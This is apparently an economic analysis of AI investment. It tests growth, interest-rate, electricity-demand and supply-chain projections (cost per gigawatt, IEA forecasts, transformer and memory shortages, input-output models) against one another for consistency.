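Studies of how bond yields react to new AI models have had mixed results. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, cites a finding by Andrews and Farboodi that US yields fell around releases of AI models, most of them proprietary. He added models that anyone can download and modify, and found that long-term yields moved in opposite directions after the two kinds of release. The total effect of AI releases on yields may therefore be smaller than Andrews and Farboodi's study suggested. The Euler equation predicts that yields will rise if a release makes people expect faster growth. The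 fall in yields could still be consistent with this if investors had expected an even better model.

Growth can also lower government bond yields by making governments safer borrowers. Wachter and Wachter calculate that an extra 2 percentage points of growth a year would reduce US public debt from about 120% of GDP to 65% over 30 years, if deficits before interest stayed the same. They think this could offset 0.2 to 0.4 points of the rise in yields.

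Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises a different objection, that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth mostly means new products, such as cures for diseases, a dollar might be worth more in the future even to richer people, who would then want to save. Chow and colleagues consider models with new goods and still find that growth raises interest rates. The objection is stronger for AI that transforms medicine than for AI that makes office work cheaper.

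### When automation removes wages

Workers do part of a country's saving, so automation might reduce the funds that pay for it. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when automation can pay for itself without workers' saving. They add up saving from three kinds of income:

total saving = s₁ × wages + s₂ × income from ordinary capital + s₃ × income from AI workers

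Each s is the share of that income its recipients save. "Breakaway" occurs when the last two terms cover the cost of maintaining the machines and automating further tasks.

Suppose an economy produces $100 billion. Workers receive $60 billion and save 10% of it, while owners receive $40 billion and save 40%. Maintaining and extending automation costs $20 billion a year. Owners save $16 billion, so they need $4 billion of the workers' $6 billion in savings. If the labour share then falls to 45%, owners save $22 billion and no longer need the workers' savings. They could cover the $20 billion even if output fell to $95 billion, because they would still save $20.9 billion. Edhan and Hellman prove the more general result that automation can help to finance itself even when it lowers output, if it moves enough income to owners.

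The result depends on owners saving a larger share of their income than workers do. If owners in the example saved only 5%, perhaps because most were retired, the same shift in income would reduce total saving from $8 billion to $7.25 billion. Edhan and Hellman cite work by Sachs and Kotlikoff in which displacement reduces what workers can save, which weakens later investment. Breakaway may also be temporary, since automating the last tasks can be expensive. In the paper's simplest case, automating another 1% of all tasks costs five times as much when machines already do 90% of them as when they do half.

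The worry in the Citrini scenario is the opposite of a saving shortage: owners save so much that firms can't sell their output. Sales and interest rates fall when people want to save more than firms want to invest, and interest rates rise when people want to save less than that. A forecast in which AI causes a slump in demand should therefore include low real interest rates, and a forecast of sustained 15% growth should include very high ones.

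## From investment to gigawatts and electricity

Even if investors find the money for new data centres, the centres need electricity to run. Three formulas connect spending with electricity and computing:

capacity = spending ÷ cost per gigawatt

electricity per year = capacity × load factor × 8.76

computing power = capacity × computing per watt

A gigawatt (GW) is a unit of power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A data centre that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh), because a year has 8,760 hours. The load factor is a data centre's average power use as a share of its capacity. For example, at $20 billion per GW, $100 billion buys 5 GW of capacity, which uses about 31 TWh a year at a load factor of 70%.

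The formulas are true by definition, but the cost per GW, the load factor and the efficiency of the chips are estimates. Published costs range from about $10 billion to more than $40 billion per GW, so the electricity implied by the same budget can differ by a factor of four depending on which cost estimate is used.

### What a gigawatt costs

Van Nieuwerburgh prices a 200-megawatt campus for training AI models at $8.2 billion, or $41 billion per GW. The building costs $2.2 billion, substations and grid connections $0.4 billion, and computing equipment $5.6 billion. He assumes that AI chips take up 70% of the campus's capacity and adds no equipment cost for the rest. If AI chips took up all of the capacity, the campus would cost $53 billion per GW.

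The server rack in the earlier GDP example gives a similar figure. It cost $4.5 million, including its share of the building, and Van Nieuwerburgh says such a rack can draw more than 100 kilowatts. At 100 kilowatts the cost is $45 billion per GW, and at 120 kilowatts it is $38 billion.

Wachter and Wachter instead use $12.5 billion per gigawatt, the midpoint of an estimate by Amodei. This is close to Van Nieuwerburgh's cost without the computing equipment, $13 billion. It is also close to the yearly cost of a complete data centre, which is about $11.5 billion, or $41 billion of capital multiplied by the 28% user cost calculated earlier. Amodei may have meant either of these, but neither is the price of a gigawatt including its chips.

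| Source | Billion dollars per GW | What the figure probably covers |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 10–15 | building and power, or one year's cost of everything |
| Meta's Hyperion data centre | 15 | building and power |
| CSIS's *The AI Power Surge* | 28 | everything, per GW still running in 2030 |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | 41 | everything, with AI chips on 70% of capacity |

The figure from CSIS, a Washington think tank, comes from dividing the $2.35 trillion of spending in its most aggressive scenario by the 84 GW in use in 2030. Some of that money replaces worn-out chips, so building a new gigawatt costs less than $28 billion in this scenario.

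Forecasts of capital expenditure, such as Goldman Sachs's forecast of $6.0 trillion of AI spending from 2026 to 2030, include chips, so the cost per GW has to include them too.

Goldman's forecast can be compared with the newest projection from the International Energy Agency (IEA). *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the IEA expects data centres worldwide to use about 1,000 TWh in 2030. *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (Euronews, 2026) attributes the figure to the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, so it depends on what governments have said they will do. An earlier IEA projection, in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, was 950 TWh, up from 485 TWh in 2025.

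The newest projection therefore implies an increase of about 515 TWh in five years. At $41 billion per GW, Goldman's $6.0 trillion buys 146 GW, which would use 515 TWh at a load factor of 40%. That is low, but some of the new chips only replace old ones, and data centres that open late in 2030 run for only part of the year. At $12.5 billion per GW, the same money buys 480 GW, and the load factor would have to be 12%, which is implausible because it would leave seven-eighths of the equipment idle. Whether the two forecasts conflict therefore depends only on the assumed cost per GW.

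### How hard data centres run

Van Nieuwerburgh describes large AI campuses as running close to full capacity around the clock, but data centres as a whole seem to run well below that. Data centres worldwide used 485 TWh in 2025, which equals 55 GW running continuously, yet Van Nieuwerburgh puts American capacity alone at about 50 GW. If the United States accounts for half of the world's data-centre electricity use, its data centres have a load factor of about 55%. One reason for the low load factor, according to the IEA, is that companies fill data centres gradually and often start with a larger grid connection than they need.

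A load factor of 70% is a reasonable compromise for a mix of old and new data centres. Raising the load factor from 50% to 90% would multiply electricity use by 1.8, while lowering the cost per GW from $41 billion to $12.5 billion would multiply it by 3.3.

### Three investment scenarios in terawatt-hours

Wachter and Wachter infer the capital in their three scenarios from companies' spending and convert it into 141, 380 and 1,020 GW of capacity. The table gives the electricity use at a 70% load factor, first using their cost per gigawatt and then using Van Nieuwerburgh's.

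| Scenario | Capital | GW at $12.5 billion | TWh a year | GW at $41 billion | TWh a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | $1.8 trillion | 141 | 865 | 43 | 264 |
| Transformative | $4.7 trillion | 380 | 2,330 | 116 | 710 |
| Singularity | $12.8 trillion | 1,020 | 6,250 | 311 | 1,910 |

The United States generates roughly 4,400 TWh a year. At the lower cost, the data centres would use about half of this in the transformative scenario and 40% more than this in the singularity scenario. They would be spread over several countries, so these comparisons only show scale.

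At $12.5 billion per GW, even the moderate scenario is hard to reconcile with the IEA's figure of 1,000 TWh, because it would leave 135 TWh for all other companies' data centres, including all of China's. At $41 billion per GW, the moderate scenario fits easily and the transformative one just about fits, but the singularity scenario needs almost twice the IEA's figure.

The conflict is less severe because the scenarios' capital stocks are levels that companies aim for after 2030, and Wachter and Wachter assume that companies close a third of the gap to those levels each year. If data centres' electricity use kept growing by 16% a year, as it does between 2025 and 2030 in the IEA's newest projection, it would reach 1,910 TWh in about 2035 and 6,250 TWh in about 2043.

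The calculation may also understate capacity, because old chips lose value but still draw power. In the moderate scenario, companies spend $441 billion a year on replacements, which buys about 11 GW at $41 billion per GW. If the equipment runs for four years, 43 GW are in use at any time, as in the table. If it runs for six, 65 GW are in use and consume about 400 TWh a year.

Measuring investment in dollars rather than gigawatts can also change a growth forecast. Van Nieuwerburgh's projection of 200 GW lies between the moderate and transformative scenarios when Wachter and Wachter measure it in gigawatts. But at about $40 billion per GW, that capacity costs $8 trillion, which lies between the transformative and singularity scenarios. The projection therefore corresponds to a GDP gain of 5% to 20% if output depends on gigawatts, or 20% to 58% if it depends on dollars.

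That 200 GW is also hard to reconcile with the IEA's projection. It is the most that announced and planned projects could add in the United States from 2026 to 2032. If developers finished five-sevenths of it by the end of 2030, it would use about 880 TWh a year, far more than the 515 TWh increase the IEA projects for the whole world. The IEA expects that some announced projects will not go ahead, which would remove the conflict.

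Putting data centres in space would avoid the grid. Wachter and Wachter cite a SpaceX filing from May 2026 that sets a goal of launching 100 GW of AI computing a year, with the first deployments as early as 2028. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, the computing equipment alone would cost $2.8 trillion a year. Goldman expects the world to spend $1.6 trillion on AI in 2030, so the goal conflicts with the spending forecast rather than the electricity forecast.

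### Can efficiency close the gap?

More efficient chips don't change the conversion from dollars to electricity unless they also change the cost per gigawatt. A gigawatt of chips uses a gigawatt at full load, however much computing it does. Efficiency reduces electricity use only if companies respond by building less capacity.

Efficiency changes how much computing each gigawatt can support. CSIS estimates that matching one H100, a leading Nvidia AI chip, took 1,400 watts in 2024 and will take 249 watts in 2030. One GW could therefore supply computing equivalent to 0.7 million H100s in 2024 and 4 million in 2030, a gain of 33% a year. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to use three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025. With efficiency gains of about 30% a year, their computing power would grow roughly elevenfold.

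Technical progress could even increase electricity use by making each gigawatt of chips cheaper. CSIS assumes that the price of an H100's worth of computing falls by 48% a year, while the power it needs falls by only about 25%. The price of a gigawatt of chips would then fall by 31% a year, and the same budget would buy more gigawatts. But only the price trend includes better algorithms. CSIS also quotes Epoch AI's estimate for hardware alone, in which the price falls by 24% a year, halving every two and a half years. With that estimate, the price of a gigawatt of chips would hardly change.

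Energy use per task has fallen much faster than energy use per computation. According to the IEA, energy use per task has recently dropped at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. If the tenfold drop applied to all their work, they must have done at least fifteen times as much of it, measured in tasks of constant difficulty. Much of the increase may come from harder tasks, since generating video or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as answering a simple question.

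*Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) adds AI computing to the Global Change Analysis Model (GCAM), which links energy, the economy and the climate. It calculates electricity use as the amount of computing times the energy per computation. In its baseline for the United States, the energy per computation stays constant, and AI uses about 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050, roughly a tenth of the country's electricity.

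The baseline assumes that computing grows very slowly. If electricity use only doubles in twenty years and efficiency doesn't change, computing also only doubles, which is 3.5% a year. When Kim and colleagues let computing per unit of energy double every 2.34 years until 2035, electricity demand falls to what they call "implausibly low levels". Because the model doesn't include an AI boom, this result doesn't show that efficiency could offset one.

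Electricity demand also depends on how much more computing people use when it gets cheaper, an effect known as rebound. Kim and colleagues tried price elasticities of −0.2, −0.7 and −1.2, where −0.7 means that a 1% fall in price increases use by about 0.7%. Electricity demand changed by no more than 5%. But the test held efficiency constant, so the price of computing probably hardly moved, which makes the result weak evidence that rebound is small.

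Suppose instead that the price of computing and the energy used per unit of computing both fall by half. At an elasticity of −0.2, people use 15% more computing and electricity use falls by 43%. At −0.7, they use 62% more and electricity use falls by only 19%. At −1.2, computing more than doubles and electricity use rises by 15%. O'Neill and colleagues argue that growth would probably far exceed any gains in resource efficiency. That is an assumption about how people behave, and price effects alone would produce such growth only if the elasticity were more negative than −1.

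Income has a larger effect in the model. The baseline income elasticity is 2.5, meaning that people use 2.5% more computing when income rises by 1%. Raising it to 3.5 increases mid-century electricity demand by about 150%. Even the baseline is above the range of 1.6 to 2.0 that Kim and colleagues take from studies of comparable services.

The next table shows the yearly change in AI's electricity use that their elasticities imply if prices stay constant and the economy grows by 15% a year, about the rate in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario.

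| Gain in computing per unit of energy | Income elasticity 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +25% | +42% | +63% |
| 180% per decade, the study's slow case | +13% | +28% | +47% |
| Doubling every 2.34 years, the rapid case | −7% | +5% | +21% |

For comparison, data centres' electricity use grows by 16% a year in the IEA's newest projection. With rapid efficiency gains, electricity use in a 15% growth scenario could therefore stay within that projection unless the income elasticity is very high. With slow gains, it would do so only at the lowest elasticity. These results are probably too low because they leave out adoption. People are using far more AI than three years ago mainly because it has become useful to them, and only slightly because they are richer.

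### Electricity per unit of GDP

Another identity covers the whole economy's electricity use, not only that of data centres:

electricity = GDP × electricity per unit of GDP

If GDP grows faster than the electricity supply, electricity per unit of GDP has to fall. According to CSIS, US electricity demand has effectively not grown over the last two decades. GDP grew by about 2% a year over that time, so electricity per unit of GDP fell by about 2% a year. IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* projects that US electricity consumption will rise by close to 2% a year until 2030.

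| | GDP growth per year | Electricity growth per year | Change in electricity per unit of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, last two decades | 2% | 0% | −2% |
| United States to 2030, economists' overall forecast | 2.5% | 2% | −0.5% |
| Extreme scenario, mid-2026 to the start of 2030 | 10.1% | 2% | −7% |
| Extreme scenario, last year | 15.4% | 2% | −12% |
| World growth of 30% | 30% | 3.6% | −20% |

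The last row uses the IEA's forecast for world electricity, which Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports as 28,200 TWh in 2025 and 33,600 TWh in 2030. If world GDP grows by about 3% a year, electricity per unit of GDP will rise slightly. Explosive growth would require it to fall, unless electricity supply grows much faster than the IEA expects.

A fall of 7% a year is more than three times the recent American rate, but it isn't impossible, because software and legal advice take much less electricity per dollar than steel. The IEA estimates that faster growth from AI would raise world energy demand by only 1% to 4% in 2035, because the growth would be concentrated in knowledge-intensive services and rich countries. That estimate excludes the energy AI itself uses and is based on much smaller productivity gains than those in the extreme scenario.

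The fall is much harder to believe given how much capital the extreme scenario needs. The scenario requires about $66 trillion of extra capital, most of it computing equipment according to Korinek and colleagues. If half of that paid for data centres at $41 billion per GW, they would have about 800 GW of capacity and use 4,900 TWh of electricity a year, more than the United States now generates.

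More efficient chips can reduce the electricity needed if the model measures capital by the computing it provides rather than by dollars spent. At CSIS's rate of improvement, chips would do 2.7 times as much computing per watt by the start of 2030. If all the new equipment were that efficient, it would use about 1,800 TWh. US electricity use would then rise by at least 40%, about as much as GDP, so electricity use per unit of GDP would not fall. If electricity use grew by 2% a year, as the IEA forecasts, electricity use per unit of GDP would have to fall by 23% over the same three and a half years. The extreme scenario and the IEA's forecast for the United States are therefore in a conditional conflict. For both to hold, much less of the new capital would have to be computing equipment, or chip efficiency would have to improve several times faster than CSIS expects.

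## Whether suppliers can deliver the buildout

Converting dollars to gigawatts assumes that somebody can supply the chips, transformers and electricians in time. One way to check this is input-output analysis, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. It traces an order back through the supply chain. For example, a data centre needs transformers, a transformer factory needs steel, and a steel mill needs transformers too.

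### An example with three industries

An input-output table lists how much each industry buys from every other industry per dollar of its own output. Here is the table, called A, for a hypothetical economy in which one industry builds data centres.

| Purchases per $1 of output | By data centres | By electrical equipment | By metals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Electrical equipment | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
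| Metals | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Building $1 of data centre takes 40 cents of electrical equipment and 16 cents of metals. The rest goes to wages, profits and imports such as chips.

Each industry has to produce what other industries use up plus what final buyers take:

x = Ax + f

Here x is the list of outputs and f is the list of final purchases. Solving for output gives:

x = (I − A)⁻¹ f

I is the identity matrix, the equivalent of the number 1 for tables. With these figures, each $1 of data centres requires 46 cents of electrical equipment and 28 cents of metals in total. Both are higher than in the first column because suppliers also buy from one another.

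For a past year, the balance x = Ax + f is an accounting identity. Using it to predict the effect of new demand requires assuming that firms keep using inputs in the same proportions, whatever those inputs cost.

Suppose final purchases of data centres rise from $100 billion to $150 billion a year. The table is in billions of dollars.

| Industry | Final purchases before | Output before | Output needed after | Capacity |
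|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 100 | 100 | 150 | 160 |
| Electrical equipment | 80 | 140 | 163 | 160 |
| Metals | 64 | 120 | 134 | 140 |

The extra data centres directly use $20 billion of equipment, which would bring the equipment industry's output to its limit. But equipment makers and metal firms also need more equipment to meet this demand. Their needs add $2.4 billion in the next round, about $0.5 billion in the one after, and $3 billion over all rounds. Data-centre construction can therefore reach only $143.5 billion, unless other final buyers give up $2.7 billion of equipment.

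The industry could expand, but that takes equipment too. The dynamic version of the model adds a term for it:

x = Ax + B × growth of capacity + f

B lists the capital goods that each industry must install to add a dollar of yearly capacity. If adding $1 of capacity in the electrical equipment industry takes $1 of electrical equipment, the industry must install $3 billion of its own products this year to make $163 billion worth next year. Its factories are already full, so this expansion leaves less equipment for data centres, and their construction drops to about $136 billion this year before it can reach $150 billion.

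### The American grid

*Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (Yao and Dvorkin, 2026) applies this kind of analysis to the equipment that connects power plants and users to the US grid. This equipment includes transformers, which change the voltage; inverters and converters, which adapt the output of solar panels, wind turbines and batteries; backup power units in data centres; and chargers for electric cars. The paper measures all of it in gigavolt-amperes (GVA), a unit close to the gigawatt.

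The researchers first estimated how much equipment the country will need each year. One GW of new generation takes 5.67 GVA of transformers, because electricity passes through several on its way to users. One GW of data centres takes another 1.25 GVA of transformers and 1.37 GVA of backup units. They then added replacements by estimating how likely equipment of each age is to fail. Their estimates imply that half of all transformers last more than about 46 years, while half of the backup units last less than nine.

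Next they calculated the materials this equipment contains. Ordinary transformers contain 66 tons of copper per GVA, and those in data centres contain 280. They estimated the supply of materials from supply-use tables, which record, for many countries, the products each industry makes and buys. From these they derived a table like A and added up the rounds of purchases. The tables have no separate industry for grid equipment, so they assigned it 4.6% of the flows for electrical machinery. They then used a model to allocate the materials, first to complete sets of equipment and then to transformers ahead of everything else.

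In the high-growth scenario, the United States needs 947 GVA of equipment in 2030 but cannot make 269.6 GVA of it, a shortage of 28.5%. In the baseline scenario, the shortage is 16.0%. Neither scenario has a shortage before 2027, when the baseline need doubles within a year.

Copper runs out first. Every type of equipment contains it, and the baseline uses 73% of the available supply in 2025 and all of it from 2027. The next table shows how other assumptions change the high-growth result.

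| Change to the high-growth scenario | Shortage in 2030 (GVA) | Share of need |
|---|---|---|
| None | 269.6 | 28.5% |
| Equipment wears out sooner | 274.1 | 28.6% |
| 6.75% more copper | 246.5 | 26.0% |
| Utilities need 10% fewer transformers | 193.9 | 22.3% |
| 70% less material from less predictable trading partners | 342.6 | 36.2% |
| Grid equipment gets 4.99% of materials, not 4.6% | 202.3 | 21.4% |
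| Grid equipment gets 4.15% | 347.2 | 36.7% |

Extra copper helps only a little because steel then runs out. Utilities could manage with fewer transformers by loading each one more heavily when temperatures allow, but this wouldn't reduce the need for inverters or backup units. The last two rows give the most reason for caution about quoting the 28.5%, because a small change in one estimated share matters about as much as a severe disruption of trade.

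The published figures also seem inconsistent. In the high-growth scenario, American factories make 631.5 GVA of transformers in 2030. At 66 tons of copper per GVA, these contain about 42,000 tons, yet Yao and Dvorkin put the copper flowing to all grid equipment that year at only 9,200 tons. The two figures could be consistent if the model's copper limit uses a broader measure than the reported flow. Even 42,000 tons is only a few per cent of annual US copper use, so equipment makers could probably outbid other buyers for it.

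In the high-growth scenario, about two-thirds of the need for data-centre equipment and car chargers goes unmet in 2030. That result depends heavily on the model's assumption that this equipment gets materials last. Technology companies are unlikely to accept being supplied last. Imports of finished transformers could also fill part of the gap, since the analysis covers only materials for equipment made in America.

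Yao and Dvorkin call their results indicators rather than forecasts, because the model has no prices, inventories or substitution. It also leaves out the capacity of individual factories, so the real shortage could be worse than the results suggest.

### Chips and memory

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced AI chips, was still short of capacity in the third quarter of 2026, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026). The shortage affected both its newest chips and advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to memory. Packaging capacity can grow fairly quickly. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reports market talk of packaging output reaching at least 200,000 wafers a month that year, and waits of at least seven to nine months for packaging machines.

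Memory supply may take longer to catch up with demand. Samsung expects the shortage to worsen in 2027 and last through 2028, and is moving 60–70% of its capacity into multi-year contracts (Chen 2026, *Samsung*). The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese supplier, doesn't expect supply to match demand before late 2028 (Herbst 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). SK Hynix thinks the shortage could last through 2030 and has already committed more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028 (Ganglani 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*).

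These companies have a reason to predict long shortages, because worried customers sign long contracts. But *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) describes investors' fear of oversupply, and *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) also raises the risk of later overcapacity. The forecasts agree fairly well about 2027 but diverge for later years.

### Power equipment and labour

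Goldman Sachs has warned that the grid is becoming AI's biggest bottleneck, according to *Power is probably the forever bottleneck* (Mills, 2026). *Bottlenecked* (Hall, 2026), a report from TD Economics, the research arm of a Canadian bank, has the most useful collection of figures.

| Input | Evidence of scarcity | Time to get more |
|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines | 110 GW of orders, when factories can make 60–70 GW a year | one of the three main makers is sold out through 2028 |
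| Power transformers | prices 77% above their pre-pandemic level | 2 to 5 years |
| Grid connections | a quarter of projects due in 2026 had disclosed no plan for power | 3 to 4 years in major markets, 7 in Northern Virginia |
| Electricians | wage premiums of 20–30% for skilled trades | 4 to 5 years of training |

Local opposition is a further obstacle. It delayed or blocked at least 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, about as much as in all of 2025.

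Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026) cites a survey in which large transformers take an average of 128 weeks to arrive, and the largest 144. A data-centre building takes about two years. A developer who orders the transformer on the day construction starts will therefore have a finished building without power for about half a year.

Goldman Sachs expects that another 52 GW of American data-centre capacity could open in 2028, according to Business Standard's *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power, gas demand* (2026). Powering all of it with new gas turbines would take about 80% of the world's yearly turbine production, so most of the capacity would need another source of power. At $41 billion per GW, the projects would cost $2.1 trillion, while the bank's baseline for worldwide AI spending averages $1.2 trillion a year.

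The 52 GW makes more sense as the capacity developers have scheduled. Goldman Sachs expects only 50–60% of the capacity scheduled for the next one to two years to open on time (*US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027*, 2026). At that rate, 26 to 31 GW would open in 2028. Even this would cost more than $1 trillion, though developers would pay part of it before 2028.

### How much of the announced spending to count

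TD Economics includes only 60–70% of announced AI spending in its forecast of real US business investment. The largest cloud companies have announced more than $750 billion for 2026 and $900 billion for 2027, so the forecast leaves out roughly $500 billion to $660 billion over two years.

The companies could still spend every dollar they announced, because TD's forecast is for real investment and part of its discount is for higher costs. If higher prices explained the whole discount, they would have to be 43% to 67% above what the companies assumed. A forecast that capex will meet its target in dollars therefore doesn't contradict TD's, but the money would buy less computing than planned.

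Part of TD's evidence is weak. Hall writes that only 5 of the 16 GW announced for 2026 were under construction, based on a count by the data firm Sightline Climate. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) describes Sightline's report as covering projects worldwide and gives typical building times of 12 to 18 months. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks construction with satellite images, says the true figure is several times higher and that two companies alone were building more than 5 GW in the United States.

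A Goldman forecast supports the objection. The American Public Power Association, a trade group for publicly owned utilities, reports that US data centres added 2.2 GW in the first quarter of 2026 and that Goldman expects another 11.5 GW by the end of the year, after allowing for delays, which makes 13.7 GW in total. If data centres take at least a year to build, those opening in 2026 must have been under construction by the start of the year. Sightline's 5 GW, the building times and the 13.7 GW total therefore can't all be right, and the satellite images suggest that the 5 GW is wrong. TD's discount may still be reasonable, because turbines, transformers and electricians are scarce whichever figure is correct.

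### Counting the same project twice

Announcements can overstate how much suppliers have to deliver. Suppose an AI company signs up for 1 GW of computing, a cloud company announces a 1 GW data centre to provide it, and a developer announces the 1 GW campus that the cloud company will rent. The press releases add up to 3 GW, but only 1 GW needs chips and transformers. If the developer asks three utilities for a connection to see which can connect the campus soonest, the utilities together will also record 3 GW of new demand.

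Order books can have the same problem. Global Data Center Hub reports that developers now order power equipment years before a project has a customer or final approval. The oil company Chevron, for example, ordered seven large gas turbines about two years before it agreed to sell the electricity to Microsoft. If three developers order turbines hoping to win the same customer, two of them may later cancel.

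Comparing the 3 GW with factory capacity could suggest a shortage that doesn't exist. Goldman's 50–60% may partly reflect such duplicates, so the discount should be smaller for a list of projects that already excludes them. Yao and Dvorkin's result also depends on how many planned projects are real. Their high-growth scenario includes 30% of data-centre projects in early planning and all those in advanced planning, while the baseline includes 10% and 75%.

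### When prices adjust

With fixed coefficients, buyers can respond to a shortage only by going without. This is the most extreme form of the weak links in Jones and Tonetti's growth model. In practice, sellers raise prices, and some buyers use less or switch to something else. In the three-industry example, the equipment needed exceeds capacity by about 2%. If buyers cut their purchases by 0.5% for every 1% rise in price, a price rise of about 4% would remove the shortage. If buyers responded to price in the same way, prices would have to nearly double to close the 28.5% gap in grid equipment.

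General-equilibrium models calculate such responses for a whole economy at once. In *Power Hungry*, Bogmans, Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) used one at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), with 25 regions and 36 industries. The model starts from records of what industries bought from one another in 2017, much like an input-output table. But its firms can substitute one input for another, and prices change until supply equals demand in every market.

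The economists raised productivity in the information technology sector until its electricity use matched outside forecasts, in which use by American data centres rises from 178 TWh in 2024 to 606 TWh in 2030. They then capped the growth of wind and solar power at its pace over the previous five years and held grid investment at the level it would have reached without AI. The table shows how much AI raises electricity prices by 2030 under current energy policies.

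| | United States | Europe | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 0.9% | 0.45% | 0.35% |
| Both constraints | 8.6% | 3.6% | 5.3% |

The paper's introduction reports the 0.9% rise under a scenario with renewable energy subsidies, but its results section reports it under current policies and gives a smaller rise with subsidies. The grid matters more than the limit on wind and solar.

In this model, everyone gets the electricity they are willing to pay for, but the constraints hurt users other than AI companies. Without extra investment in the grid, energy-intensive manufacturing in the United States grows by 0.3 percentage points a year less, and GDP by 0.1 points less. AI companies can easily outbid the manufacturers because electricity makes up only 4% of the American technology sector's costs in the model in 2030. A price rise of 8.6% therefore increases those costs by only about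 0.3%.

The IMF model can't show whether data centres will open on time, because Bogmans and colleagues took the demand forecasts as given. It also makes substitution look easier than it is for a utility waiting for one particular transformer. In the simulation, AI raises world GDP growth by 0.5 percentage points a year, but this follows from the productivity increase the economists put in, so it isn't independent evidence of faster growth.

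### How far ahead these tests work

Fixed coefficients are roughly accurate over two or three years. With the average wait, a large transformer ordered in December 2026 would arrive in May 2029, so capacity opening in 2028 depends mostly on orders companies have already placed. An electrician who starts training now will qualify in 2030 or later.

Supply limits are a strong objection to the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, which could require about 800 GW of new data centres by the start of 2030, with 230 GW added each year. That yearly addition is more than three times the world's annual production of gas turbines and about seventeen times what Goldman expects the United States to add in 2026. Solar panels and batteries could provide some of the power, but they also need inverters and transformers.

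Such a test is not very informative over ten years, because the result depends on how fast suppliers expand. If they add 5% a year, their capacity is 1.1 times today's after two years, compared with 1.4 times if they add 20%. After ten years, the figures are 1.6 and 6.2. Manufacturers can also replace copper with aluminium in many products, and companies can import equipment or build data centres in other countries. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reports that developers are already turning to flexible power use and technologies they once considered too unwieldy. A projected shortage for 2036 therefore depends mostly on a guess about how much suppliers will invest before then.

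## Sets of projections that cannot all hold

Resolving one conflict between projections can create another. For example, high spending and low productivity gains can both hold if AI revenue comes out of wages, but then the labour share cannot stay stable. Finding such conflicts requires applying several constraints at once. In each of the five sets below, removing any one projection makes the rest consistent.

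| Projections | Grade | When they could all hold |
|---|---|---|
| Real output rises; real spending on that output falls | Contradiction | Never |
| AI spending follows Goldman Sachs's path; it earns 10%; TFP rises by less than 1% in ten years; AI revenue comes only from added output | Conditional conflict | If data centres cost almost nothing to run and customers keep almost none of the gain |
| Output per worker soars; the labour share is stable; average pay stagnates | Contradiction | Never |
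| US growth passes 15% by 2030; electricity use grows by 2% a year; chip efficiency follows its trend | Conditional conflict | If less than a tenth of the extra capital is in data centres |
| Investors expect growth of about 15%; real interest rates stay near today's; households save as the Euler equation predicts | Conditional conflict | If an extra dollar loses very little value as people get richer |

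### Rising output and falling spending

News reports differ on what happens to output in the Citrini scenario. NDTV's *Booming Profits, Rising Joblessness* describes steady GDP growth with unemployment above 10%, while Fortune describes a deflationary spiral. Both can be right if prices fall faster than output grows, so that dollar spending shrinks. But real output can't rise while real spending on it falls, because both measure the same quantity.

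Steady GDP growth in this scenario also requires productivity to rise quickly. If GDP grew by 2% a year from the start of 2026 to June 2028 while unemployment rose from 4% to 10.2%, output per worker would have to grow by 4.8% a year, two and a half times its recent rate.

Citadel Securities argues that a lasting slump would require near-total replacement of workers, no government response, hardly any investment and unlimited growth in computing. The first condition is too strong, because in the earlier example where nobody spent more, output fell by 27% even though workers still received 45% of it. The argument about computing is better. If computing becomes more expensive than the workers it would replace, firms will stop replacing them. Forecasts of mass layoffs by 2028 are therefore hard to reconcile with forecasts that memory chips will be scarce until then.

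### High spending, a normal return and low productivity

AI companies need to make $1.2 trillion after running costs in 2030 to earn a 10% return on the spending Goldman Sachs projects. If all of that comes from added output, that output must be worth at least 0.9% of a $130 trillion world economy. Acemoglu's 0.66% is not far below that, but the 0.9% rests on very generous assumptions, which make the conflict look smaller. The table shows the effect of replacing these assumptions one at a time, keeping each change.

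| Change in assumptions | TFP gain needed over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9% |
| Running costs take half of AI revenue | 1.8% |
| Only half of the ten-year gain arrives by 2030 | 3.7% |
| Customers keep half of the gain | 7.4% |

If the same gains applied worldwide, Penn Wharton's 1.5% would be enough only in the first row, and Aghion and Bunel's 6.8% in every row except the last.

Changing the required return makes little difference, because most of the $1.2 trillion covers depreciation. A return of 5% lowers each figure by about a fifth. If companies spend 30% less than Goldman projects, Acemoglu's estimate just meets the requirement in the first row but not those in the others. The projections therefore conflict under any realistic combination of these assumptions.

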